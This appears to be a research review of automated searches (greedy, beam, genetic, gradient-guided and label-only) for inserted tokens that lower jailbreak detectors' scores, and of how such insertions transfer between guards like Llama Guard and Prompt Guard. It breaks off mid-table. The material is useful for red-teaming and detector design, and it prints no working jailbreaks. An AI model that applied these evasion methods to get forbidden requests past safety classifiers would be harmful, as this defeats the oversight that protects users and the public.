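# Automated search for adversarial token insertions that evade jailbreak detectors

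## What jailbreak detectors do and what inserted tokens change

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer has forbidden, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the training leaves gaps, so many developers also run a jailbreak detector. This is a separate classifier that scores the text going into or coming out of the model and blocks what looks like an attempt to get forbidden help.

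Detectors also miss some forbidden requests. A program can try adding different words or characters to a forbidden request until an addition lowers the detector's score while the request still works. The added text is called an insertion, and the trial and error is called automated search. A detector is less reliable the more often this search succeeds.

### One request through the system

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for help breaking into a hospital's network. An input detector scores the request before the protected model (the language model it guards) processes it. If the score is too high, the system sends back a stock message and, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe in *SelfGrader* (2026), never runs the protected model. If the score is low enough, the request goes through, but the protected model may still refuse it. If the model answers, an output detector can score the answer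 before the user gets it.

In *SoK*, a survey of such systems, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the detector lets the exchange pass and the protected model still produces harmful content. An insertion must therefore lower the detector's score without preventing the harmful answer. These requirements conflict because the insertion also reaches the protected model, where the wrong addition can garble the question or spoil the answer. Output detectors are even harder to evade because the attacker controls the model's answer only indirectly.

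### What detectors read and return

The detectors that need the least computing power are small text classifiers, which developers make by fine-tuning (training further) an existing language network on labelled examples. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* has 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers of a network, and a smaller version has 22 million. Each reads up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and returns a label, benign or malicious, with a score between 0 and 1. In Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. These classifiers detect only explicit attempts to override a developer's or user's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful, so they are not designed to flag a dangerous question in plain words. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes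 a still simpler design, which combines three shallow networks with 47 million parameters in all and returns a verdict in about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Other detectors are themselves language models. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The model reads guidelines that list what is and isn't allowed in each category, then the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It returns the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the categories it violates. The score is the probability the model gives that first word. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the guidelines, which a small classifier does not allow.

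Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a middle label, "controversial", for content that some operators would block and others would allow. Strict mode treats this content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. For the largest version, strict mode did better on one collection of test prompts (91.4 against 76.0 on F1, which reflects both missed harm and wrongful blocks), while loose mode did better on another (82.8 against 68.9). Some of a detector's apparent errors therefore reflect disagreement about what should count as unsafe. When it judges an answer, Qwen3Guard also reports whether the answer is a refusal. A streaming version judges the answer token by token, so the system can stop the protected model mid-sentence.

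A probe works on something other than words. It is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for every token on its way to an answer. In the simplest kind, the score of a text of $n$ tokens is

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built more elaborate probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Since the protected model computes its activations anyway, a probe costs almost nothing extra. Their best ones did about as well as full language models acting as guards, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now runs such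 probes in Gemini.

### Scores, thresholds and wrongful blocks

Detectors of all kinds usually reduce a text $x$ to a score $s(x)$, and the system blocks the text when $s(x)$ is greater than a threshold $\tau$. An insertion only has to bring the score just below $\tau$, even if the request still doesn't look innocent. This is harder when the score starts far above $\tau$.

Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a detector blocks. At a rate of 0.1%, a million harmless exchanges produce 1,000 wrongful blocks. If the same traffic also held 100 real jailbreaks and the detector caught every one, ten in eleven blocks would still be wrongful. Meta reports that its 86-million-parameter classifier catches 97.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 wrongful blocks per million harmless exchanges.

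In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured a probe's trade-off between catching jailbreaks and blocking harmless texts. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and blocked 6.8% of harmless texts. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced these rates to 59.5% and 3.7%. On the same collection, Prompt Guard 2 blocked only 0.4% of harmless texts but caught 48.5% of jailbreaks, far below the rate Meta reported on its own test. Llama Guard caught 28.9% of jailbreaks and 97.4% of openly harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect.

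Better training shifts this trade-off but does not remove it. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained a later Llama Guard to write a short analysis before its verdict. On test prompts with adversarial framing, the share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 51.3% to 92.1%, while the share of its blocks that were correct fell from 84.5% to 71.0%. Developers with many users tend to care more about whether blocks are correct. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both kinds of error, and gave the most weight to wrongful blocks of ordinary traffic.

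### Why added text can move a score

A person would judge a request the same way after tokens are inserted, because the request is still there. A detector may score it differently, because its score depends on whatever features happened to separate harmful from harmless text in its limited training data. Inan and colleagues, for example, had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and set aside a quarter of them for testing.

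Fomin's experiment suggests how specific such learning can be to the training datasets. When training and test texts came from the same 18 datasets, a probe ranked a random malicious text above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. On datasets left out of training, the figure was 91.2%. A classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy, using the model's internal features, so a detector can do well in testing by recognising, for example, that office emails are harmless. Fomin does not attribute the whole gap to such shortcuts, because removing the 14 most suspect features hardly changed the result.

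Jailbreak detectors can rely too heavily on single words. *InjecGuard* (2024) documents detectors that blocked harmless sentences because of one word common in attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) traces this to the training data, where attacks share certain words, positions and subjects, and harmless examples with the same traits are scarce. These correlations cause wrongful blocks, but for adversarial insertions, correlations between a feature of the text and the label "harmless" matter more. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited a widely used training set in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled harmless, and found that guards had learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Guards trained on more varied safe answers did this much less. In the others, suppressing a small set of internal components removed about 79% of the resulting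 misses without retraining. Qwen Team addressed the same problem in the training data with paired examples, such as an unsafe question about making a bomb and a safe one about making a cake, so that the detector can't use the words they share to distinguish safe from unsafe.

Text length and the position of harmful words also affect detection. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), guard models' scores often jump from low to near-certain at a single telling fragment, and several guards lose accuracy when the decisive words come early in a long text. Length affects the simple probe above partly because its score depends on an average over tokens, so a short harmful passage counts for less when more text surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that use the highest value over the tokens instead of the average.

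A tokeniser divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the detector's vocabulary may differ from the protected model's. The same string can then be split into different tokens, and into more or fewer of them. A word that reaches the protected model whole may therefore reach the detector as fragments that carry little meaning for it. Meta changed Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser to withstand odd spacing and broken-up tokens. Because the classifier can take in at most 512 tokens at once, Meta also advises operators to split longer texts and scan every segment.

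The protected model is also usually better than the detector at understanding text. Meta found no multilingual version of the base network for its 22-million-parameter detector, and the detector's score on the ranking measure that Fomin used drops from 99.5% in English to 94.2% across several languages. A large chat model may understand all of those languages. Detectors also get worse after release. Leong points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) that a fall in a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 80% goes unnoticed until somebody labels new texts and checks.

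### Where the added tokens go

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three placements of added tokens. Here, $P$ is the original request, $\alpha$ is a sequence of added tokens, $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots$ are single added tokens (unrelated to the threshold $\tau$), and a plus sign joins pieces of text. The last column of the table counts the sets of tokens that could be the added ones when a defender knows only that at most 20 of the 100 tokens in a text are additions.

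| Placement | Form | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix, at the end of the request | $P + \alpha$ | 20 |
| One inserted block, at any point | $P_1 + \alpha + P_2$ | 1,810 |
| Scattered tokens | $P_1 + \tau_1 + P_2 + \tau_2 + \cdots$ | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

Each row includes the one above it as a special case. A defender can test every suffix quickly and every block more slowly, but cannot test every scattering. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens when they wrote their paper, but they included the case to anticipate future attacks.

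The inserted tokens can be obvious to a human reader, and the added string can be longer than the request, because the sender of a jailbreak only needs to evade the detector. Research on image classifiers, by contrast, concentrated on changes too slight for people to notice.

### Rewording, role-play and ciphers

Many jailbreaks add no separable string. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes token-level attacks, which search directly over the input tokens, from meaning-level or instruction-level attacks, which people or other language models write in natural prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) draws the line more sharply by describing a meaning-level jailbreak as fluent text, about as probable as ordinary writing, with no short run of tokens whose removal would disarm it. Removing a suffix leaves the bare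 request for the detector to judge, but if the request consists of role-play, little remains once the role-play is removed.

Rewording a request changes its words but keeps its aim. Role-play puts the request into a fiction or gives the model a character to speak for. Enciphering a request, or translating it into a language that safety training barely covered, fits neither description neatly, because it replaces nearly every token and depends on the protected model's ability to recover the meaning. Researchers also disagree on the border between token-level and semantic attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* classes as token-level a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, while Lin and colleagues class the same method as semantic.

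In Lin and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Llama Guard 3 flagged 93 of 100 prompts that carried machine-optimised suffixes, but only 62 of 82 that a language model had reworded. This doesn't show that added tokens are easier to detect in general, because all the attacks were designed to overcome a chat model's refusals rather than to evade a detector. For Llama Guard, the suffix only added an odd string after a harmful request. The 93% detection rate therefore doesn't indicate how well the detector would do against a search aimed at its own score.

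## How automated search finds insertions that lower a score

An automated search needs an exact goal. Let $x$ be a message, $\alpha$ an insertion, and $x \oplus \alpha$ the message with the insertion in it. The searcher chooses a set $A$ of allowed insertions, such as all sequences of five words, and then tries to solve

$$\min_{\alpha \in A} \; s(x \oplus \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(x \oplus \alpha) = 1$$

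where $s$ is the detector's score, and $E$ equals 1 if the message still has its intended effect and 0 if it doesn't. A spam email keeps its effect if a reader can still understand the advertisement and follow the link. In practice the search can stop as soon as the score drops below the threshold.

An automated search cannot try every insertion. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows $50{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, five-word sequences, and a computer that scored a million of them per second would need about ten billion years. A cleverer exact method is unlikely to help in general. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a closely related problem, finding the few changes to a text that most raise a classifier's probability for a chosen label, is NP-hard. This means that an efficient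 method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Practical searches therefore test a tiny share of the possibilities and accept an insertion that lowers the score enough.

### Why the two demands conflict

The words that raise a detector's score are often the words that carry the message, so changing them tends to spoil it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured this on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. They tested TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. It succeeded on 85.0% of film reviews from IMDB and 93.2% of business reviews from Yelp. But when people judged whether the altered reviews kept their meaning, the average rating was only 3.28 out of 5. In one review, the program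 changed "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". When the researchers required closer synonyms and sentences more similar to the originals, and added a grammar checker, the success rate fell to 13.9% on IMDB and 5.3% on Yelp.

Insertions damage a text less than swaps do because the original words stay in place. A paragraph of harmless text added below a spam advertisement leaves the advertisement readable, but the same words scattered through its sentences might not.

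### Good word attacks on spam filters

Spammers were inserting words to evade filters long before language models had detectors. Filters had learned which words were common in legitimate email, so spammers added those words to their advertisements. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how well these attacks worked and how much better they worked when a spammer could test the filter first.

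They trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up weights:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the email and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the word's weight, and $b$ is a constant. Words typical of spam have positive weights, and words typical of legitimate email have negative ones. The first filter, naive Bayes, calculates each weight separately from the word's frequency in the two kinds of email. The second, a maximum entropy filter, adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate email. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

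The simplest attacks used no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made emails look more like spam, probably because spammers had already used random words so often. Common English words helped, but a spammer would have needed at least 845 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam worked best. When they were chosen using the collection of ordinary English that worked best against each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

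In the other attacks, the spammer could send test emails and see the filter's label for each one, but not its score. The search began with one legitimate email and one spam email. It changed the legitimate email into the spam email one word at a time, stopping when the label changed to "spam". This produced an email just on the spam side of the threshold. The search then added words from a 23,000-word dictionary to this email, one at a time. Any word that changed the label back to "legitimate" was a good word.

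A quick version stopped once it had found a set number of good words. A slower version also looked for the good words with the largest weights. It compared these words by adding a spammy word to the borderline email and checking which good words could outweigh it.

| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed against maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
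| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Slow search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary email, but it was much easier to evade by testing because it relied heavily on a few words. A single word could take a typical blocked email 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

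The slow search is worth running only if the spammer can reuse the words enough times to justify the queries. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million spam emails through. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test emails might be too many.

### Greedy choice and its blind spot

As a simple example, suppose a spam filter gives an advertisement a score of 2.5 and blocks anything that scores 1.0 or more. The spammer can add four words that lower the score: "agenda" (by 0.6), "thesis" (by 0.5), "regards" (by 0.4) and "draft" (by 0.3).

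Greedy search tries every available word, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats. It first adds "agenda", which brings the score to 1.9, then "thesis" for 1.4 and "regards" for 1.0. The filter still blocks a score of exactly 1.0, so the search adds "draft", which brings the score to 0.7. No other choice would have passed the filter with fewer words, because when a filter only adds up weights, greedy search finds the lowest score possible for any given number of words.

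Now suppose the filter has also learned that the phrase "book club" is typical of legitimate email. "Book" and "club" each raise the score by 0.1 on their own, but together they lower it by 1.7. Adding just these two words would bring the advertisement's score to 0.8. Greedy search doesn't find them, because it tries words one at a time and each of these raises the score by itself. If the spammer adds at most three words, greedy search stops at 1.0 and fails, although "agenda book club" would score 0.2.

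Lei and colleagues identified a condition under which greedy search can't go far wrong. Let $g(S)$ be the benefit that the searcher can get from a set of changes $S$. The condition is that a change $c$ never helps more when the searcher has already made other changes:

$$g(S \cup \{c\}) - g(S) \;\geq\; g(T \cup \{c\}) - g(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T$$

If this holds, and allowing more changes never reduces the benefit, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible benefit. The word "club" breaks the condition because it does not lower the score on its own but lowers it by 1.8 when "book" is present. Lei and colleagues proved that two simplified kinds of neural network meet the condition, but classifiers that respond to phrases and context may not.

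### Beam search and genetic search

Beam search reduces the risk of an early mistake by keeping several candidates. In each round it extends all of them by one word and keeps the best $b$ results, where $b$ is the beam width. Greedy search is beam search with $b = 1$. In the invented filter, a beam of width five would keep "book" or "club" as its fifth candidate in the first round and find the pair in the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, thousands of other words might rank above "book", and the beam would then have to be thousands wide to keep it.

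Genetic search keeps a population of complete candidates and changes them over many rounds. Mutation replaces a word at random. Crossover builds a new candidate from parts of two existing ones. Selection gives candidates with lower scores a better chance of contributing to the next round. Suppose random mutation has produced these two candidates, each with three added words:

- "agenda book thesis", with a score of 1.5
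- "agenda regards club", with a score of 1.6

The filter would block both, but the good words make up for "book" and "club", so their scores are low enough that selection may keep them. Crossover then fills each of the three places with the word from one parent or the other, at random. One time in four, it takes "book" from the first parent and "club" from the second, producing "agenda book club", which scores 0.2 and gets through.

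Theorists study the same effect on an artificial problem called Jump. Each candidate is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and the best one is all ones. Adding ones improves a candidate until only $k$ zeros are left. Changing only some of those zeros then makes it worse, so the search has to change all $k$ at once to improve it. *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k* (2024) recounts a proof that mutation alone needs on the order of $n^k$ steps, which is 100 million for $n = 100$ and $k = 4$. Crossover can be far faster because it can combine two candidates whose zeros are in different places.

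Crossover works only if the population stays varied. According to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), the usual analysis assumes that mutation first spreads the candidates over many different near-solutions, and crossover then combines two of them. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) notes that crossover without mutation does badly in small populations because the candidates soon become too similar.

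### The four parts of an attack

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks on text classifiers, each with its own code, test data and rules. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced software to make them comparable by building every attack from the same four parts. It included 16 published attacks, and developers could also use the parts to produce extra training examples for a classifier.

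| Part | What it determines | In the invented spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | When the attack has succeeded | The score is below 1.0 |
| Transformation | Which changes the search can make | Add one of six words |
| Constraints | Which altered texts are acceptable | At most three added words, and a readable advertisement |
| Search method | Which changes to try, and in what order | Greedy, beam or genetic search |

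This separation matters because a loose constraint can make a search method look good. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than an earlier genetic search, but TextFooler also accepted poorer synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler 91.1%, but the genetic search needed an average of 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler.

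### How the search methods compared in 2020

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) used TextAttack to compare search methods under identical transformations and constraints. They attacked two kinds of classifier common at the time, BERT (an early pretrained language network) and the older LSTM. All the attacks replaced words with synonyms, so the results are only indirect evidence about insertions. The table shows the results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The Yelp reviews are long, and the film reviews are about a sentence each. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

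| Search method | Success on Yelp | Queries on Yelp | Success on film reviews | Queries on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | 55.3% | 232 | 55.6% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Ranked greedy search first blanks out each word to measure how much the score depends on it, then replaces the words in order of importance. Its query count grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of full greedy search grows with the square of the length. Particle swarm search is another population method, and it also copies words from the best texts found so far into its candidates.

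Genetic search used more queries than the wide beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. This is consistent with genetic search's earlier win over TextFooler, because TextFooler uses ranked greedy search, the weakest method in the table.

Combinations like "book club" may have been rare in these tests. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on networks like BERT may nearly meet the condition that Lei and colleagues described, in which case greedy choices lose little. They recommend ranked greedy search when texts are long or time is limited, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise.

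### What gradients, scores and yes-or-no answers reveal

A searcher who has a copy of the detector can compute its gradient, which describes how the score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent the text. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, explain that a single backward pass through the network is enough to estimate the effect of every possible change:

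$$s(x') - s(x) \approx \nabla s(x)^{\top}(x' - x)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the numerical forms of the text before and after the change. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate and that the rest of the text stays the same. Neither assumption is usually true, so researchers combine the gradient with other methods. *HotFlip* (2017), for example, uses the gradient to estimate which single character change will most mislead a classifier, and beam search to find changes that work well together.

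Lei and colleagues compared these approaches on a neural spam filter, allowing each to change at most 20% of the words in an email. A search that used only the gradient changed the filter's answer for 3.4% of emails. Greedy search on the actual scores changed it for 24.9%, and a combination of the two changed it for 45.3% in about a quarter of the time that greedy search took. The combined search used the gradient to pick up to five words at once, tried combinations of replacements for them, and kept the combination with the best actual score. It did better partly because this filter's scores varied slightly at random, which could hide the effect of changing one word but was less likely to hide the effect of changing five.

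With enough queries, a search guided only by a detector's scores works nearly as well as one guided by its gradients. In 12 of Yoo and colleagues' 15 comparisons, ranked greedy search succeeded at least as often with scores alone as with gradients, though it used more queries. A defender who keeps the detector's parameters secret but returns exact scores therefore mostly just slows the search down.

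A yes-or-no answer gives the spammer much less information than a score. In the invented filter, adding "agenda" lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.9, but the answer is "blocked" both times, so the spammer can't tell that the word helped. Lowd and Meek's borderline email avoids this problem because its score is so close to the threshold that a single good word changes the answer.

Another solution is to start with a message that already gets through and make it more like the intended one. Lowd and Meek did this in *Adversarial Learning* for filters that add up word weights. Their method undoes a change to the intended message, or replaces two changes with one, wherever the result still gets through. When it can do neither, the message has fewer than twice the minimum number of changes.

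*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended this to filters for which either the blocked messages or the allowed ones form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A searcher who sees only yes-or-no answers can get as close as desired to the smallest successful change without working out where the filter's boundary runs, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. But the proof assumes that the searcher can submit any combination of feature values, which real text doesn't allow, and a neural network's regions may not be convex.

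More recent experiments show that yes-or-no answers are enough to attack neural text classifiers too. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested five such attacks on BERT. Each swapped random words for synonyms until the label changed, then tried to improve the altered text without changing the label back. On Yelp reviews, with a limit of 200 queries each, the attacks succeeded 97% of the time.

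Two attacks with access to scores succeeded only 32% and 38% of the time within the same query limit. TextFooler, one of the two, normally needs about 400 queries for a Yelp review because it changes words one at a time until the label changes. The attacks that had only labels changed the label quickly by altering many words at random, then used their remaining queries for repairs. The lower success rates therefore don't mean that scores are less informative than labels.

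The lack of scores mainly reduces the quality of the altered text. The four older yes-or-no attacks changed between 17% and 34% of the words in a Yelp review, while LBA, the new method, changed 8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the older methods' greedy repairs, which settle one word at a time and never return to it. LBA can revisit any word it has changed, and it tracks which positions have most often been involved in a changed label.

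Even LBA often damaged the message. On short film reviews, with a limit of 50 queries, it succeeded 91% of the time. Guo and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to label the altered reviews. It gave the original label to only 66% of them, although it had labeled 92% of the unaltered reviews correctly. In many of the apparent successes, the alterations may have changed the review's meaning, which would make the classifier's new answer correct.

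Hiding scores therefore makes a search take more queries or produce worse results, but doesn't prevent it. Giving random wrong answers adds little protection. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer can repeat each test and take the most common answer, while the extra errors hurt legitimate users. The added queries may also help the defender, since many similar messages can reveal a search.

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed AI systems may likewise return only labels, scores or generated text. Researchers have now applied these families of search to language models and the detectors that guard them.

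## When an insertion works on other requests and other detectors

A search costs queries, so an insertion is worth more to an attacker who can reuse it. Researchers call successful reuse transfer, and it can take three forms:

- An insertion found for one request also works on other requests to the same detector.
- An insertion found with one detector also works on a different detector.
- An insertion found on an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, also works on a closed system, which outsiders can only query.

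*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of image models, counts an attack as transferring only if it works on the second system without any adaptation to it. Adjusting an insertion until it evades the second detector is a second search, and counting that as transfer would overstate how much detectors have in common.

### Word lists for filters the spammer never tested

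The good words that spammers add to their emails transfer easily from one email to another. Both filters that Lowd and Meek attacked add up word weights, so a list of words $\alpha$ lowers every score by the same amount, as long as the email doesn't already contain some of the words:

$$s(x \oplus \alpha) = s(x) + \sum_{i \in \alpha} w_i$$

If the weights in the list add up to −1, every blocked email that scored no more than 1 above the threshold gets through.

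Insertions are less certain to transfer between filters. In the attack that needed no queries, the spammer picked the words that were most frequent in a public collection of ordinary English relative to a public archive of spam. The table shows how many of these words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Source of ordinary English | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
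|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written British English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussion messages | 257 | 149 |

The best source against one filter was the worst against the other, although both filters had learned from the same emails. Naive Bayes sets its weights by comparing word frequencies, as the spammer did, so the spammer had in effect built a rough copy of it from public text. That copy was less useful against the other filter, which learned differently.

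### Transfer rates between detectors

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, altered texts to fool small toxicity classifiers and then gave the same texts to Llama Guard 2. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, 8% to 15% of the successful alterations also fooled Llama Guard 2. A direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded 80.5% of the time. The 8% to 15% range counts both toxic texts that Llama Guard 2 missed and harmless texts that it flagged. For toxic texts alone, 31% to 42% of the successful alterations also fooled it.

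On Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the alterations transferred to Llama Guard 2. An alteration could count as transferring only if Llama Guard 2 had classified the original comment correctly, and it detected only about 6.5% of the toxic comments because its policy doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. The low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that Llama Guard 2 was robust.

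High transfer rates can be just as misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, searched for jailbreaks against seven safeguards around the chat model Vicuna-7B, using the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set. The safeguards were an eight-billion-parameter guard model, two probes, two filters for odd text, and two methods that change the chat model's input. Jailbreaks found against the other safeguards got past the guard model and produced a harmful answer only 0% to 2% of the time.

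Among the other six safeguards, jailbreaks worked 71.7% of the time on the safeguard used to find them and 69.5% of the time on the others. But four of the six blocked almost nothing in this test, so the jailbreaks had little to overcome. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed this because they also tried every jailbreak on the unprotected model, where 73.5% worked.

Attacks on a guard that reads both images and text can almost completely fail to transfer to other guards. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), altered images caused the targeted guard to flag harmless inputs as unsafe 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but caused other guards to do so only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The guards included Llama Guard, LLaVA Guard and Qwen Guard. These attacks caused false alarms, so they are only indirect evidence about evasion.

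### Why detectors share weaknesses

Of the proposed causes of transfer, a shared base model, the pretrained network that developers fine-tune, has the strongest evidence. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small chat models that had all received the same safety training. They called a jailbreak reliable if a model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. A jailbreak that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another built from the same base model 75.0% of the time. The rate fell to 60.9% when the other model's base had been trained from scratch on the same data, and to 58.7% when it had been trained on different data. Changing the data therefore lowered the rate much less than retraining did. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern.

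Attacks can also transfer between related detectors. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) made harmless prompts that Llama Guard blocked, then tested them on two Aegis guards fine-tuned from Llama Guard. One blocked the prompts at least as often as Llama Guard did, and the other at least 90% as often. In *RAID* (2025), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, attacks transferred at least 77.6% of the time between detectors built on the image network CLIP. Attacks made on two other detectors transferred at most 34.5% and 18.5% of the time.

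Fine-tuning on different data may not remove a weakness inherited from the base model. Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the internal component that contributed most to successful attacks on their classifiers. The classifiers built on BERT had the same such component whether they were fine-tuned on Jigsaw or ToxiGen. Those built on RoBERTa, a similar network, also shared a component, but not the same one as BERT. The experiment can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its pretrained parameters, because classifiers with the same base model shared both.

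The evidence that shared training data helps insertions transfer between detectors is mixed. Lowd and Meek's filters were trained on identical data but had different weaknesses, and pretraining data mattered little in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Several detectors can still learn the same mistake from fine-tuning data, as happened with the guards that learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety.

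An insertion that works by breaking a telling word into fragments should transfer better between detectors with similar tokenisers, since a detector with the same vocabulary would receive the same fragments. The evidence is indirect. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* attributes its low transfer rates to the guards' different image encoders, which turn images into numbers. Text guards with different tokenisers usually also differ in base model and training data, so the tokeniser's effect is hard to isolate.

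Detectors with nothing obvious in common can also rely on the same misleading features. Yang and colleagues normally designed their harmless prompts to trigger only the target guard. When they dropped that requirement, WildGuard, a separately developed guard, blocked 86% of the prompts made to trigger Llama Guard 3. Image classifiers may share features in this way too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 image models, reports that attacks made on models trained to resist attack transferred better than attacks made on ordinary models. This may be because such training removes a model's quirks, leaving only attacks that exploit features other models also use.

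### From an open model to a closed system

An attacker who prepares an insertion on an open model doesn't know which detectors a closed system has, and the insertion must get past all of them as well as the protected model's refusals. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes this kind of transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training.

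One study tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models to find out what makes transfer more likely. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. Pairs of very similar models never showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity seems to be a cause of transfer, because training one model to imitate another's harmless answers increased both. All these experiments used open models, so they don't measure the transfer rate to closed systems.

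A closed system may also contain an open detector. Yang and colleagues identified which of four open guards a system used from its responses, and they were right for every system they tested. An operator who uses a popular guard therefore can't assume that attackers won't identify it. Yang and colleagues did not try to identify fully proprietary guards, which they describe as a harder problem.

Defenders can also use transfer. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the safeguard tries each prompt on small models first. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe answers from the small models, while jailbreaks written for large models often produced some. A few unsafe answers are enough to flag a prompt, but some jailbreaks had no effect on a given small model.

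### When another detector helps

Suppose a search finds 100 insertions that pass detector A. Of these, 40 also pass detector B and 10 also pass detector C. These figures don't determine how many pass all three.

| Overlap between B's and C's misses | Pass B and C | Pass only B | Pass only C | Pass neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
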